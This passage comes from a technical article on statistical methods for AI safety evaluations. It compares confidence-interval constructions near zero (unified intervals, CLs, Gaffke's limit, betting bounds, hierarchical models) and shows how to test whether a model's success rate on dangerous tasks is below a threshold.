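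Mandelkern and Schultz keep Neyman's construction but apply it to a different estimate of μ. The natural estimate is the number of flags minus the expected false alarms, which can be negative. They use the best-fitting allowed value instead, so with b = 3 every count from 0 to 3 gives an estimate of zero. They treat these four counts as one result, add up their probabilities, and use the sum when building the acceptance regions.

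These intervals guarantee coverage, are never empty, and change from upper limits to two-sided intervals without a choice by the evaluator. For the noisier judge, the 90% interval is 0 to 4.69 for any count from 0 to 3. For a judge that has no false alarms and flags nothing, the interval is 0 to 2.62, so the noisier judge now gets the looser limit.

But the method gives the same interval for 0 flags as for 3, which wastes evidence the evaluator has collected. If the judge catches every harmful transcript, 0 flags means that the batch contained none, while 3 flags might all be genuine.

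The physicist Carlo Giunti changed only how Feldman and Cousins's method ranks results. In the denominator of their ratio, he replaces the best-fitting value of μ with an average of μ, weighted by how well each value fits the result. When there are no flags, the best-fitting value is 0, but this average is 1 for any background. With b = 3, the change lowers the denominator for zero flags from 5.0% to 1.8%, so zero flags ranks higher and stays in the acceptance regions of larger values of μ. Mandelkern and Schultz give the resulting 90% interval as 0 to 1.86. The interval still gets shorter as the background grows, so Giunti's method only reduces the problem.

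Giunti and Laveder compare these methods by their power to exclude false values. Methods with the same coverage can differ in how often they exclude values above and below the true score. Near the boundary, unified intervals exclude higher values more often than the two newer methods do, and lower values less often. When the true score is near zero, Giunti and Laveder consider it unreliable to exclude slightly higher values that the experiment can barely distinguish from the true score. On this criterion, they rank Mandelkern and Schultz's method first, Giunti's second and the unified method last.

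A safety evaluator has reason to rank them differently. To clear a harmless model, the evaluator has to exclude higher values, and Giunti and Laveder want the power to do that to be small near the boundary. Low power there protects against overconfident limits, but it also means that evaluators fail to clear safe models.

### Flat-prior credible intervals

An analyst who treats all non-negative values of μ as equally plausible before seeing the data gets a posterior proportional to (μ + b)ⁿe^(−μ) after n flags. The upper limit is the value with 90% of the posterior below it. With no flags, the posterior doesn't depend on the background b, so the limit is 2.30 for any b.

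The flat-prior upper limit equals the CLs limit for every count, as long as the background is known. The posterior probability of values above U is P(N ≤ n | U) divided by P(N ≤ n | 0), which is the CLs ratio. The two limits are also equal for normal measurements with a known standard error. In these cases the flat-prior limit therefore never undercovers, and an evaluator can describe it as either a degree of belief or a conservative limit on the long-run error rate.

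Feldman and Cousins object that the flat prior has no basis in Bayesian theory. A prior that is flat in μ isn't flat in the square root or the logarithm of μ, and nothing in the problem determines which scale to use. With a prior proportional to 1/√μ, another supposedly neutral choice, the limit after no flags would be 1.35 instead of 2.30. They think Bayesian methods are most useful for combining the data with real prior knowledge, for example from tests of similar models.

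Two-sided credible intervals have a further problem. Marchand, Strawderman and colleagues (2008), in *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means*, studied the shortest interval that holds a share 1 − α of the flat-prior posterior. They proved that its lowest coverage lies between

1 − 3α/2 and 1 − 3α/2 + α²/(1 + α).

This is between 85.0% and 85.9% for a 90% interval, and between 92.5% and 92.7% for a 95% interval. The proof applies to measurements whose errors follow certain symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution, but not to counts.

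In the normal case at the 90% level, coverage is 90.9% when the true value is zero and stays above 90% up to about one standard error. It is lowest at about 2.7 standard errors, then rises towards 90% again. The worst error rate is close to 1.5α, the same as for flip-flopping and for a similar reason. After a low measurement, the shortest interval starts at zero and leaves out the full 10% at the top, while after a high one it leaves out 5% at each end. Where coverage is lowest, the interval ends below the true value about 9% of the time and starts above it about 5% of the time.

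Marchand and colleagues show that a Bayesian analyst can lose coverage by using the data to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval, even when the choice follows a fixed formula. Always reporting the upper limit avoids this loss.

### The methods on the judge example

The table gives the upper end of each 90% interval for the judge with b = 3. The last column shows the chance that an evaluator could exclude a rate of 3 harmful transcripts per 1,000 if the model never produced any.

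| Method | 0 flags | 1 flag | 3 flags | Chance of an upper end below 3 if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit planned in advance | empty | 0.89 | 3.68 | 42.3% |
| Unified interval | 1.08 | 1.88 | 4.42 | 19.9% |
| Roe and Woodroofe's conditioning | 2.42 | about 2.9 | about 4.8 | 19.9% |
| CLs, or flat-prior upper limit | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.36 | 19.9% |
| Power-constrained, 50% minimum | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0% |
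| Mandelkern and Schultz | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 0% |

The methods' limits differ most after 0 flags and are much closer after 3, when the count equals the expected background. After 0 flags, the unified limit is the lowest among the methods whose intervals are not empty. After 1 flag, only the planned limit is lower. After 3 flags, the unified limit is slightly above the CLs limit.

The planned upper limit is the most useful for deciding whether to clear the model. It would clear a harmless model twice as often as the unified interval or CLs. If the true rate were exactly 3, it would wrongly clear the model 6.2% of the time, within the 10% allowed. The unified interval and CLs would do so only 1.7% of the time, so they are more cautious than the stated level requires. The drawback of the planned upper limit is that it occasionally gives an empty interval, though an empty interval still excludes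 a rate of 3.

The methods also differ in how much they depend on the assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose the evaluator expected three false alarms, but the judge raises none on this model's transcripts. A true rate of 1.1 per 1,000 would then produce no flags 33% of the time, and each time the unified limit of 1.08 would be too low. The CLs limit after no flags is 2.30 whatever false-alarm rate the evaluator assumes, so the mistake would not affect it. This matters for AI judges because an evaluator usually measures false alarms on one set of transcripts and applies the figure to another.

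### Avoiding flip-flopping without the likelihood ratio

*Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* argues that pairing a 90% central interval with a 95% upper limit is enough to fix flip-flopping, so the more elaborate likelihood ratio isn't needed.

The comment also disputes the name "unified". Central intervals start at zero when the count is low, because negative values are impossible, and have a positive lower end when the count is high. For the judge, the change comes after 6 flags rather than after 5. Intervals built from other rankings also change automatically from one-sided to two-sided, so this property is not unique to the likelihood ratio.

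The paper also warns that readers may mistake the top of a unified interval for an ordinary upper limit. When b = 3, the top of a 90% unified interval is above the true value about 94% to 100% of the time, depending on μ. This calculation uses a smoothed version of the Poisson distribution to remove the effect of whole-number counts. The top of a 90% central interval, however, is a 95% upper limit for every μ. The paper suggests calling the unified figure the "upper edge of the confidence interval" so that nobody attaches the wrong confidence level to it.

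These points seem right, so the unified method's one clear advantage over the simple pairing is that its intervals are never empty. The comment explicitly excludes empty intervals from its discussion. An evaluator whose counts are rarely far below the expected background could reasonably choose the pairing, which is easier to explain and needs no special software.

A recent proposal shows why avoiding empty intervals is not enough. Lu and Wu (2026), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Constrained Parameters via Valid Prior-Free Inferential Models*, consider the common case where the standard error or the background is only an estimate. Their approach, called an inferential model, has three steps.

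1. Write the measurement as a function of the true value and an unobserved random error.
2. Choose a random set of values that is likely enough to contain that error.
3. Solve for the true values that these errors allow. If none of those values is possible, use zero.

Lu and Wu test each candidate true value by how often these sets are compatible with it, and keep the candidates for which that frequency is above a fixed level. The method needs no prior. In simulations with 10,000 runs at each setting, its coverage stayed close to the stated level for normal measurements and at or above it for counts. The coverage of flat-prior credible intervals fell below the stated level in some settings. Lu and Wu also offer a variant for counts that smooths out the effect of their being whole numbers and has coverage closer to the stated level.

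For normally distributed measurements, though, their formula gives the ordinary central interval with everything below zero cut off. If the measurement is two standard errors below zero and the standard error is known precisely, the 90% interval shrinks to the single point 0.

Counts can produce nearly the same result. Suppose the judge raised 60 false alarms on 20,000 harmless transcripts and then flagged nothing in 1,000 new ones. Lu and Wu's basic formula gives a 90% interval from 0 to 0.07 harmful transcripts per 1,000. A perfect judge would have to flag nothing in more than 30,000 transcripts to support an ordinary 90% limit that low. The interval has valid coverage and isn't empty, but the background objection applies to it much more strongly than to the unified interval.

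### Reporting the whole curve

Fraser and colleagues think the search for a better interval is a mistake. An interval divides the values of μ into accepted and rejected at one confidence level, and they would rather publish two curves that show how the data bear on every value.

The first is the likelihood function, the probability of the observed count under each μ. After no flags it is proportional to e^(−μ), whatever the background. After one flag with b = 3 it is proportional to (1 + μ/3)e^(−μ). They also suggest drawing it for negative μ, down to −b. Negative values are impossible, but a peak far below zero is a sign that the expected background is wrong.

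The second is the p-value function, which gives the position of the observed count in the distribution expected under each μ. Because counts are whole numbers, the function gives a range for each μ, from the probability of a lower count to the probability of a count at least as low. If the judge raises one flag, the range is 5.0% to 19.9% at μ = 0 and 0.2% to 1.7% at μ = 3. For a threshold of 3 per 1,000, this shows that a count this low would be very unusual at that rate. The same curve also gives an interval at any confidence level.

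They apply the method to data from a search for the top quark, which recorded 27 events against an expected background of 6.7. If the background is treated as known, the probability of a count that high from background alone is about 3 in 100 million. Allowing for the uncertainty in the background, which had a standard error of 2.1, raises that probability by a factor of nearly a thousand, to about 2.6 in 100,000, which is still strong evidence for a signal.

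Fraser and colleagues also object that the ends of a unified interval lose their separate meanings. Each end of a 95% central interval has a 2.5% error rate, but the error rates at the two ends of a unified interval vary with the true value. This is awkward when the lower end is used to judge whether there is any effect.

Fraser and colleagues were responding to Mandelkern's 2002 review, which brought the physicists' problem to statisticians and was published with five comments. Mandelkern compared the methods and found that they give substantially different intervals when an improbable result implies an estimate beyond the boundary. According to Fraser and colleagues, most of the commenters still looked for a good interval. The exception was Leon Jay Gleser, who suggested using the likelihood function as the measure of evidence. Mandelkern had proposed his own interval two years earlier,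 but he agreed in his reply that in ambiguous cases it may be best to present the likelihood function instead of an interval.

The drawback of a curve is that someone still has to choose, before seeing it, how small a p-value must be for a model to count as safe. But others can apply their own standard to a published curve, and for a single unknown rate it takes up no more room than a chart of error bars.

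### Disagreements about mathematics and about purpose

Calculation can settle much of this dispute. Cousins's conditioned intervals miss a true value of zero half the time, flat-prior two-sided intervals can fall to about 85% coverage, and pairing the right confidence levels prevents the loss of coverage from flip-flopping. These results hold whatever one thinks an interval should do.

The background objection is different because both sides agree on the numbers. When there are no flags, the likelihood function is the same for a perfect judge and a noisy one. People who want an interval to reflect the evidence this particular result gives about μ conclude that the limit should be the same for both judges. Roe and Woodroofe designed their conditioning to achieve this. Lu and Wu consider the same property a fault, and criticize the Bayesian interval for not changing with the background when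 there are no events.

Feldman and Cousins want a published interval to have a known error rate over many experiments, including those whose results other people will combine or compare. For that purpose, a limit of 1.08 after a lucky run is acceptable, because less lucky runs produce higher limits and the overall error rate is correct. Users of CLs and power-constrained limits also care about the error rate, but they accept limits that are right more often than stated to avoid excluding values that the test could barely detect.

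For an AI evaluator, the choice depends on who will use the number. A developer who has promised to act at a fixed threshold can use an upper limit planned in advance, because only the long-run rate of wrong clearances matters. A reader who wants to learn about a model from one run of a noisy judge is better served by the CLs limit of 2.30 than by the unified limit of 1.08, because a noisy judge that flags nothing provides no stronger evidence of safety than a perfect judge that flags nothing.

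## Partial-credit scores and repeated attempts at the same tasks

The pass-rate formulas assume that every attempt either succeeds or fails and that attempts are independent. Many AI evaluations break these assumptions. Some give partial credit, such as the share of an attack's steps that the model completes, and many run the model on each task several times.

### Zero width again

Suppose an evaluator scores each attempt between 0 and 1, so that the true score μ is a mean. Most software estimates it with Student's t interval,

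x̄ ± t·s/√n,

where x̄ is the observed mean, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t is a multiplier slightly larger than the 1.96 of the normal formula. If all 100 scores are 0, then s is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap interval has zero width too, as it does for pass rates.

A model can score zero on every attempt even if its true score is above zero. For example, a model that earns half credit on 2% of its attempts and no credit on the rest has a true score of 1%, but it has a 13% chance of scoring zero on 100 attempts in a row.

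One positive score is not enough to make the t interval reliable. With one score of 0.5 and 99 zeros, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.3%. A model that earns half credit on 3% of attempts and no credit on the rest has a true score of 1.5%. It has a 19% chance of earning half credit at most once in 100 attempts, which puts the upper limit below the true score.

In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) calculated the exact coverage of several intervals when the possible scores are 0, ½ and 1, for 3,321 combinations of their probabilities. The worst coverage of the 95% t interval was 6% with 5 attempts, 12% with 10 and 31% with 30. Coverage is this low for models that nearly always get the same score. For example, a model with a 98.75% chance of scoring 0 on each attempt will score 0 on all ten attempts 88% of the time, and the interval then excludes its true score.

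### Upper limits for scores between 0 and 1

A valid upper limit on the mean requires a maximum possible score. If scores had no maximum, a very large but very rare score could raise the mean without appearing in the test, so no amount of data could rule out a high mean.

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses nothing but the maximum and the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent and every score lies between 0 and 1, the upper limit is

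x̄ + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For 100 attempts at 95% confidence, this bound adds 12.2 percentage points to the observed mean. It adds the same amount whether the scores are all zeros or half zeros and half ones, so it doesn't take advantage of scores that hardly vary.

The empirical Bernstein limit uses that information. It assumes independent attempts with the same distribution of scores, and in Maurer and Pontil's 2009 version it is

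x̄ + √(2s² ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

After 100 zeros the first two terms vanish. The third remains because s may be too small by chance, and it comes to 8.7%.

Gaffke's limit is much tighter. It also assumes independent attempts, which must share the same mean, and it works as follows.

1. Add one imaginary score of 1 to the n observed scores.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that add up to 1, with all such sets of weights equally likely.
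3. Compute the weighted average of the n + 1 scores.
4. Repeat this many times. The 95% upper limit is the value that 95% of the averages stay below.

If every observed score is 0, the average equals the weight of the imaginary score. That weight exceeds u with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, so the limit is 1 − α^(1/n), the same as for a pass rate with no successes. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) note in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data* that Gaffke's interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval for any pass/fail data.

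| One-sided 95% upper limit when every score is 0 | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t, bootstrap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hoeffding | 27.4% | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 45.3% | 8.7% | 0.86% |
| Gaffke | 13.9% | 2.95% | 0.30% |

With 20 attempts, the empirical Bernstein limit is worse than Hoeffding's, although it was designed to exploit low variation. It becomes better than Hoeffding's at 52 attempts.

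When every score is 0, an evaluator can get Gaffke's upper limit more simply by counting any score above 0 as a success. With no successes in 100 attempts, the upper limit on the chance of earning any credit is 2.95%. No score exceeds 1, so the mean score can't exceed that chance, and 2.95% is an upper limit on the mean too. No valid method can give a smaller upper limit, because the scores might be pass/fail, and the Clopper–Pearson limit after no successes is already the smallest possible for pass/fail scores.

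Gaffke's method is more useful when the model has earned some partial credit. For one score of 0.5 and 99 zeros, the chance that the weighted average exceeds u (when u is below ½) is

2(1 − u)¹⁰⁰ − (1 − 2u)¹⁰⁰.

This equals 5% at u = 3.6%, so the upper limit is 3.6%. Counting the half credit as a full success would raise the limit to 4.7%. The empirical Bernstein limit is 10.6%, and the Hoeffding limit is 12.7%.

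### Limits from betting

Another family of limits comes from an imaginary bet. To test whether the true score could be as high as m, a gambler who thinks it is lower starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a share λ of it on each attempt. If the attempt scores x, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 − λ + λ(1 − x)/(1 − m).

If the true score is m, the bet is fair, and if the true score is higher, the gambler loses on average. The expected final sum is therefore at most 1 unit, so the gambler ends with 20 units or more at most 5% of the time. If the sum reaches 20 units, the evaluator can exclude m at 95% confidence.

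If all 100 attempts score zero, a gambler who stakes everything on each one ends with (1 − m)⁻¹⁰⁰ units. This is at least 20 for any m above 2.95%, so the limit is 2.95%, the same as Gaffke's. But a single score of 1 would have left this gambler with nothing. Staking half each time avoids that risk but raises the limit to 5.7%. Practical methods adjust λ as the scores come in.

Ming and colleagues report that for independent attempts, the evaluator may choose the best constant λ afterwards. The resulting limit is still never below Gaffke's. In Abraham's comparison, two-sided 95% intervals from 30 attempts had an average width of 0.27 for Gaffke, 0.32 for betting, 0.47 for Hoeffding and 0.85 for empirical Bernstein.

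The advantage of betting is that it doesn't need independent attempts. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) states the weaker condition under which the betting approach is valid, which concerns the expected score of each attempt given the scores before it. For an upper limit, the gambler must have no advantage at any point if the true score is m or more. An agent that keeps notes from one attempt to the next could satisfy this condition although its attempts are not independent. (Some betting limits also remain valid if the evaluator looks at the results repeatedly, which the next section takes up.)

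### What the proofs about Gaffke's limit establish

Gaffke proposed the underlying test two decades ago in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis*, but could not prove that it was valid for every sample size. Evaluators with partial-credit scores therefore had to choose between limits with a proof, such as Hoeffding's, and Gaffke's much tighter limit, which had none. Vlassis and Thomas proved Gaffke's conjecture in July 2026, in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, so the limit has at least its stated coverage for any number of independent attempts and any distribution of scores within the range.

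Ming and colleagues found that the interval's width approaches that of the ordinary normal interval as the number of attempts grows, so the guarantee adds almost no width in large samples. They also proved that the method is not optimal, because with two or more scores, another valid rule never does worse and sometimes does better. For three or more scores, however, the known improvement applies only when at most two scores differ from the candidate mean being tested, so it may not shorten any interval that an evaluator would report. Whether a better rule could shorten intervals in ordinary use is an open problem.

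Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, proved that when scores are never negative, a valid lower limit can beat Gaffke's only if it ranks the possible datasets from weakest to strongest in a different order.

For a safety claim based on partial-credit scores, Gaffke's limit now looks like the best default. It is no harder to use than the others, because Abraham has published free Python and R packages that compute it in under a millisecond.

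### What evalstats recommends

Software may use a different method. Arawjo based the evalstats package on simulations of small evaluations with 15 to 100 items, including artificial data with an excess of zeros and random subsets of real benchmark results. The package uses the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and a method Arawjo calls logit-t for numeric scores.

The logit of a mean m is ln(m/(1 − m)), which maps the range between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A t interval computed on the logit scale and converted back can't extend past 0 or 1. But a mean of exactly 0 has no finite logit, so if all 100 scores are 0, the software has to use another rule. An evaluator should find out which rule it used before quoting the result as an upper limit.

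Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case, and strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, kept its stated coverage on numeric scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the sample grew.

These defaults suit comparisons between models and prompts, which the package is built for. Arawjo chose them by weighing coverage against width in simulations, which doesn't prove that coverage never falls below 95%. For example, the Wilson interval's upper end is too low after a run of failures. An evaluator who wants to clear a model as safe should use Clopper–Pearson for pass/fail results and Gaffke for partial credit instead of the defaults.

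### Fifty tasks, twenty attempts each

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 tasks, runs each one 20 times and sees no successes. If all 1,000 attempts are independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.30%.

But success often depends more on the task than on luck. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. Repeating a task then adds no information, and the evaluator has learned only that the model can't do these 50 tasks. The upper limit on the share of tasks it can do is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, nearly twenty times as high.

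The right figure depends on whether the evaluator wants benchmark accuracy (on these 50 tasks) or generalized accuracy (on all tasks like them). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes these two measures.

For benchmark accuracy, the limit is 0.30% even if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Let θᵢ be the model's success rate on task i and θ̄ the average over the 50 tasks. The chance of no success in all 1,000 attempts is the product of the fifty terms (1 − θᵢ)²⁰. For a given average, this product is largest when all the rates are equal, so it is at most (1 − θ̄)¹⁰⁰⁰. Unequal difficulty can therefore only make the limit more conservative. This reasoning is valid only if the 20 attempts at each task are independent once the task is fixed. They would not be independent if a fault in the test environment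 spoiled all 20.

For generalized accuracy, the 50 tasks are a random sample from a wider population, and θ is the average success rate over that population. The chance that 20 attempts at a randomly chosen task all fail is the population average of (1 − θᵢ)²⁰, where θᵢ is the success rate on task i. For a given θ, this average is largest when the model either always succeeds or always fails on each task, in which case it equals 1 − θ. The chance of no successes on any of the 50 tasks is therefore at most (1 − θ)⁵⁰, which gives an upper limit of 5.8% for θ. This limit holds however much success rates vary between tasks, and any lower limit requires an assumption about that variation.

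The evaluator can get the same result from Gaffke's method by averaging the 20 scores on each task and treating the averages as 50 partial-credit scores. This also works when the model has succeeded on some attempts. The evaluator can't use the betting method to count all 1,000 attempts separately. A failed first attempt suggests that the task is hard, which lowers the expected score of the second and violates the condition that the method requires.

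Applying Gaffke's method to the task averages assumes that the tasks are drawn at random, so that each draw has the same expected score before anyone knows which task it is. For a fixed set of tasks with different means, Bissias and Learned-Miller show that Gaffke's lower limit bounds only the largest mean. By the same reasoning, the upper limit bounds only the smallest mean, which is of little use for a claim about the average. After a run of zeros, the argument from the product of the θᵢ avoids this problem.

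### Which accuracy a safety claim needs

A claim that a model can't carry out cyberattacks is about generalized accuracy, because attackers will try tasks beyond the 50 in the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a narrower claim, for example that the model can't break into a specific system that the evaluator has copied for the test.

The difference is greatest when there is only one task. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at "The Last Ones", which gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on its success rate for that simulated network. But the attempts covered only one network, so the 95% upper limit on the share of similar networks it could take over is 1 − 0.05, or 95%. The test therefore provides almost no information about that share.

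Even results from 50 tasks only support a claim about a population from which those tasks could be a random sample. Evaluators usually write or choose their tasks by hand, and the tasks can resemble each other. If the 50 tasks were variations on 10 kinds of attack, and the model succeeded on either all or none of the variations of each kind, the limit would be 25.9%.

An evaluator who can run 1,000 attempts would get the tightest limit on generalized accuracy by using 1,000 different tasks with one attempt each, which gives 0.30% without any assumption about difficulty. But good tasks are expensive to write, and repeated attempts do add some information. If a task counts as a success when at least one of its 20 attempts succeeds, the evaluator has seen 50 failures in 50 tasks. The 5.8% is therefore also an upper limit on the share of tasks that the model could do at least once in 20 tries.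 This is a stronger claim than one about single attempts, and it is relevant because an attacker can usually try again.

### Estimating how much the tasks differ

Evaluators with some successes in their data can estimate how strongly attempts at the same task are correlated. Let B be the variance of the success rate between tasks, and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. With n tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the observed score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

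B/n + W/(nm).

More attempts per task reduce only the second term. The first term drops out for benchmark accuracy, which is why NIST found that the standard error across questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The relative sizes of B and W vary from one test to another. NIST tested 22 models, and a group of them averaged about 83% on two parts of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Their repeated answers to the same question varied more in the part about whether arguments are logically valid than in the part with word problems about simple tables, where more of the variation was between questions. Repeated attempts would therefore help more on the logic questions.

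When nothing has succeeded, the estimates of B and W are both zero. Miller recommends cluster-robust standard errors for related questions, and Bowyer and colleagues give the formula as

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/N²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, N is the total number of attempts, ȳ is the observed score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different attempts at the same task. If every y is 0, every term is 0, so the standard error is 0 too.

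The clustered method's upper limit is still too low when one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. The observed score is then 0.1%, and the clustered standard error is 0.099%, slightly smaller than the ordinary one. The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 0.26%, below the 0.30% that an evaluator could claim after no successes, even if all 1,000 attempts were independent. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals have poor coverage when the dataset is small.

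### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes how success rates vary from task to task, instead of leaving the variation to be estimated from the data alone. In the one that Bowyer and colleagues use, the rate for each task comes from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution. Its mean is θ, the generalized accuracy. The number d controls how similar the tasks are, and the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(d + 1). The chance of 20 failures in a row on a random task is the product, for j from 0 to 19, of

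(d(1 − θ) + j)/(d + j).

Raising this to the 50th power and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit for any assumed correlation.

| Correlation between attempts at the same task | 95% upper limit after no success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 5.8% |

Knowing the correlation would not be enough to calculate the limit, which also depends on the shape of the distribution. A common shortcut divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) times the correlation, where m is the number of attempts per task. For a correlation of 0.5, this reduces 1,000 attempts to about 95 and gives a limit of 3.1% rather than 1.7%.

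A Bayesian analyst handles the unknown correlation by giving d a prior distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use an exponential prior with a mean of 1 for d and a uniform prior for θ. With no successes on the 50 tasks, the 95% upper limit is then just over 3%. If the analyst expected the tasks to be more alike and gave d a mean of 10, the limit would be about 2%. Both priors are defensible, and 1,000 failures provide very little evidence about which is better, because without any successes the analyst can't see whether the model's rare successes would be concentrated in a few tasks.

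The generalized linear mixed models that NIST recommends have the same weakness. They assume that each result depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and that the difficulties follow some distribution. On ordinary benchmark data, they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. Results from other AI models can show which questions are hard, but for an AI model that never succeeds, the best-fitting ability is still minus infinity and the usual standard error no longer works. The analyst again has to supply a prior or use another kind of limit.

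The evalstats package includes versions of its intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo has left validating them to future work. If no attempt succeeded, an evaluator making a safety claim can report the 5.8% limit, which doesn't require a model of difficulty. A lower figure from a hierarchical model is worth adding if the evaluator states the prior and shows how the figure changes under other priors.

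## Showing that a model is below a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes a dangerous task in at least 1% of attempts. To release a model without those safeguards, the developer needs evidence that the model's true success rate θ is below τ = 1%. An upper confidence limit on θ can provide that evidence with a known error rate, as long as the evaluator chooses the threshold, the confidence level and the number of trials before the test.

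### The claim as a test

The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate θ is at or above the threshold τ. After k successes in n trials, the evaluator calculates the probability that a model with θ = τ would succeed k times or fewer. If this probability is below 5%, the evaluator rejects the assumption and claims that the model is below τ. This happens exactly when the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is below τ. A model with a rate above τ is even less likely to have k or fewer successes, so the chance of wrongly claiming "below τ" is at most 5% for every model at or above the threshold.

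A common mistake is to test whether the model is significantly above the threshold instead of below it, find that it is not above, and report this as a sign of safety. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed with a model's help and 6 of 50 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 8 percentage points, which is not significantly above zero (p = 0.14). But the 95% upper limit on the uplift is about 20 points, so the trial is compatible with a large effect.

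Testing for "above", where a model passes unless its rate is significantly above the threshold, also makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. With τ = 1%, a model with a true rate of 10% would pass 39% of the time with 20 trials and 73% of the time with 3. If the evaluator tests for "below" instead, no model can pass with 3 trials, because even a model that fails all three has an upper limit of 63%.

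*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the same warning about claims that two systems perform equally well. It recommends declaring in advance the largest difference that would still count as "the same", then checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Very large tests have the opposite problem, because an effect far too small to matter can still be significantly different from zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, has more than eleven thousand paired trials, so it tests whether the effect is smaller than a margin.

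The upper limit should be one-sided, since only an upper limit that is too low can clear an unsafe model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. When there are no harmful answers, it uses the top of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the upper limit only half of the allowed error probability. At the paper's 99% confidence level, showing that the rate is below 1% would take 528 harmless answers with this formula and 459 with a one-sided limit chosen in advance.

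### Below, above or undecided

Many tests support neither "below" nor "above". An evaluator can allow for this by computing a one-sided 95% lower limit L as well as the upper limit U, and reporting

- "below τ" if U < τ,
- "at or above τ" if L > τ,
- "undecided" otherwise.

With τ = 1% and 299 trials, the report is "below" after no successes, "undecided" after 1 to 6, and "at or above" after 7 or more.

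If τ is fixed in advance, this rule names the wrong side at most 5% of the time. There are two cases to check.

1. Suppose θ ≥ τ. The only wrong report is "below τ", which requires U < τ. Then U is also below θ, and a 95% upper limit is below the true score at most 5% of the time.
2. Suppose θ < τ. The only wrong report is "at or above τ", which requires L > τ. Then L is also above θ, which happens at most 5% of the time.

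The range from L to U is only a 90% interval because it can miss the true score on each side with a probability of up to 5%. The report's error rate is lower because the true score is on one side of τ, so only a miss toward τ can make the report wrong. If θ is 3%, for example, a lower limit of 4% misses the true score but still leads to the correct report.

Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, proposed a similar change to the ordinary comparison of two groups. They dropped the assumption that the groups could be exactly equal, which they considered unrealistic, and found that their procedure detects a given difference more often at the same error probability. A researcher using it concludes either that one group is higher or that the direction is not yet determined. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), a post on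 a statistics blog, quotes two researchers who trace the idea to Abraham Wald in 1947 and Erich Lehmann in 1959. For a threshold of 1%, an evaluator who split the 5% between the two sides would need 368 failures in a row to report "below", compared with 299 under the three-way rule.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) splits the 5% error allowance evenly between the two ends of its intervals. It audits decision rules that come with a guarantee to keep errors under a stated level, and classifies each guarantee as kept, broken or undetermined from a two-sided 95% interval for how often the rule breaks it. Cases still undetermined after 2,000 simulated draws got 10,000. The stricter 2.5% limits are useful here because looking at the data twice gives two chances of an error, and 2.5% for each look adds up to no more than 5%.

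The same reasoning works with more than one threshold. Goeman, Solari and Stijnen (2010), in *Three‐sided hypothesis testing*, test whether a treatment is worse than, equivalent to or better than another. They divide the possible true effects into non-overlapping regions. Since only one region contains the true effect, testing each region at 5% leaves at most a 5% chance of excluding the right one. According to *TST Tutorial*, a researcher who already planned to test for equivalence loses no power by adding the other two claims. An uplift study could use this method to test whether a model misleads novices, makes little difference or helps them substantially.

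### When switching sides is harmless

An evaluator who uses the three-way rule decides after seeing the data whether to report "below" or "above". This is harmless because τ was fixed and only one of the two reports can be wrong for a given model.

An evaluator is flip-flopping if they look at the result before choosing whether to publish an upper or a lower limit as the finding, for example "below 2%" after a low result and "above 3%" after a high one. Suppose the measurement is normally distributed and the evaluator switches from an upper to a lower limit at some point c. If the true value is within 1.64 standard errors of c, the published "95%" limit is wrong 10% of the time, 5% because the measurement was too low and 5% because it was too high. An evaluator who wants to publish whichever limit looks more interesting should use 97.5% limits, which bring the total error rate back to 5%.

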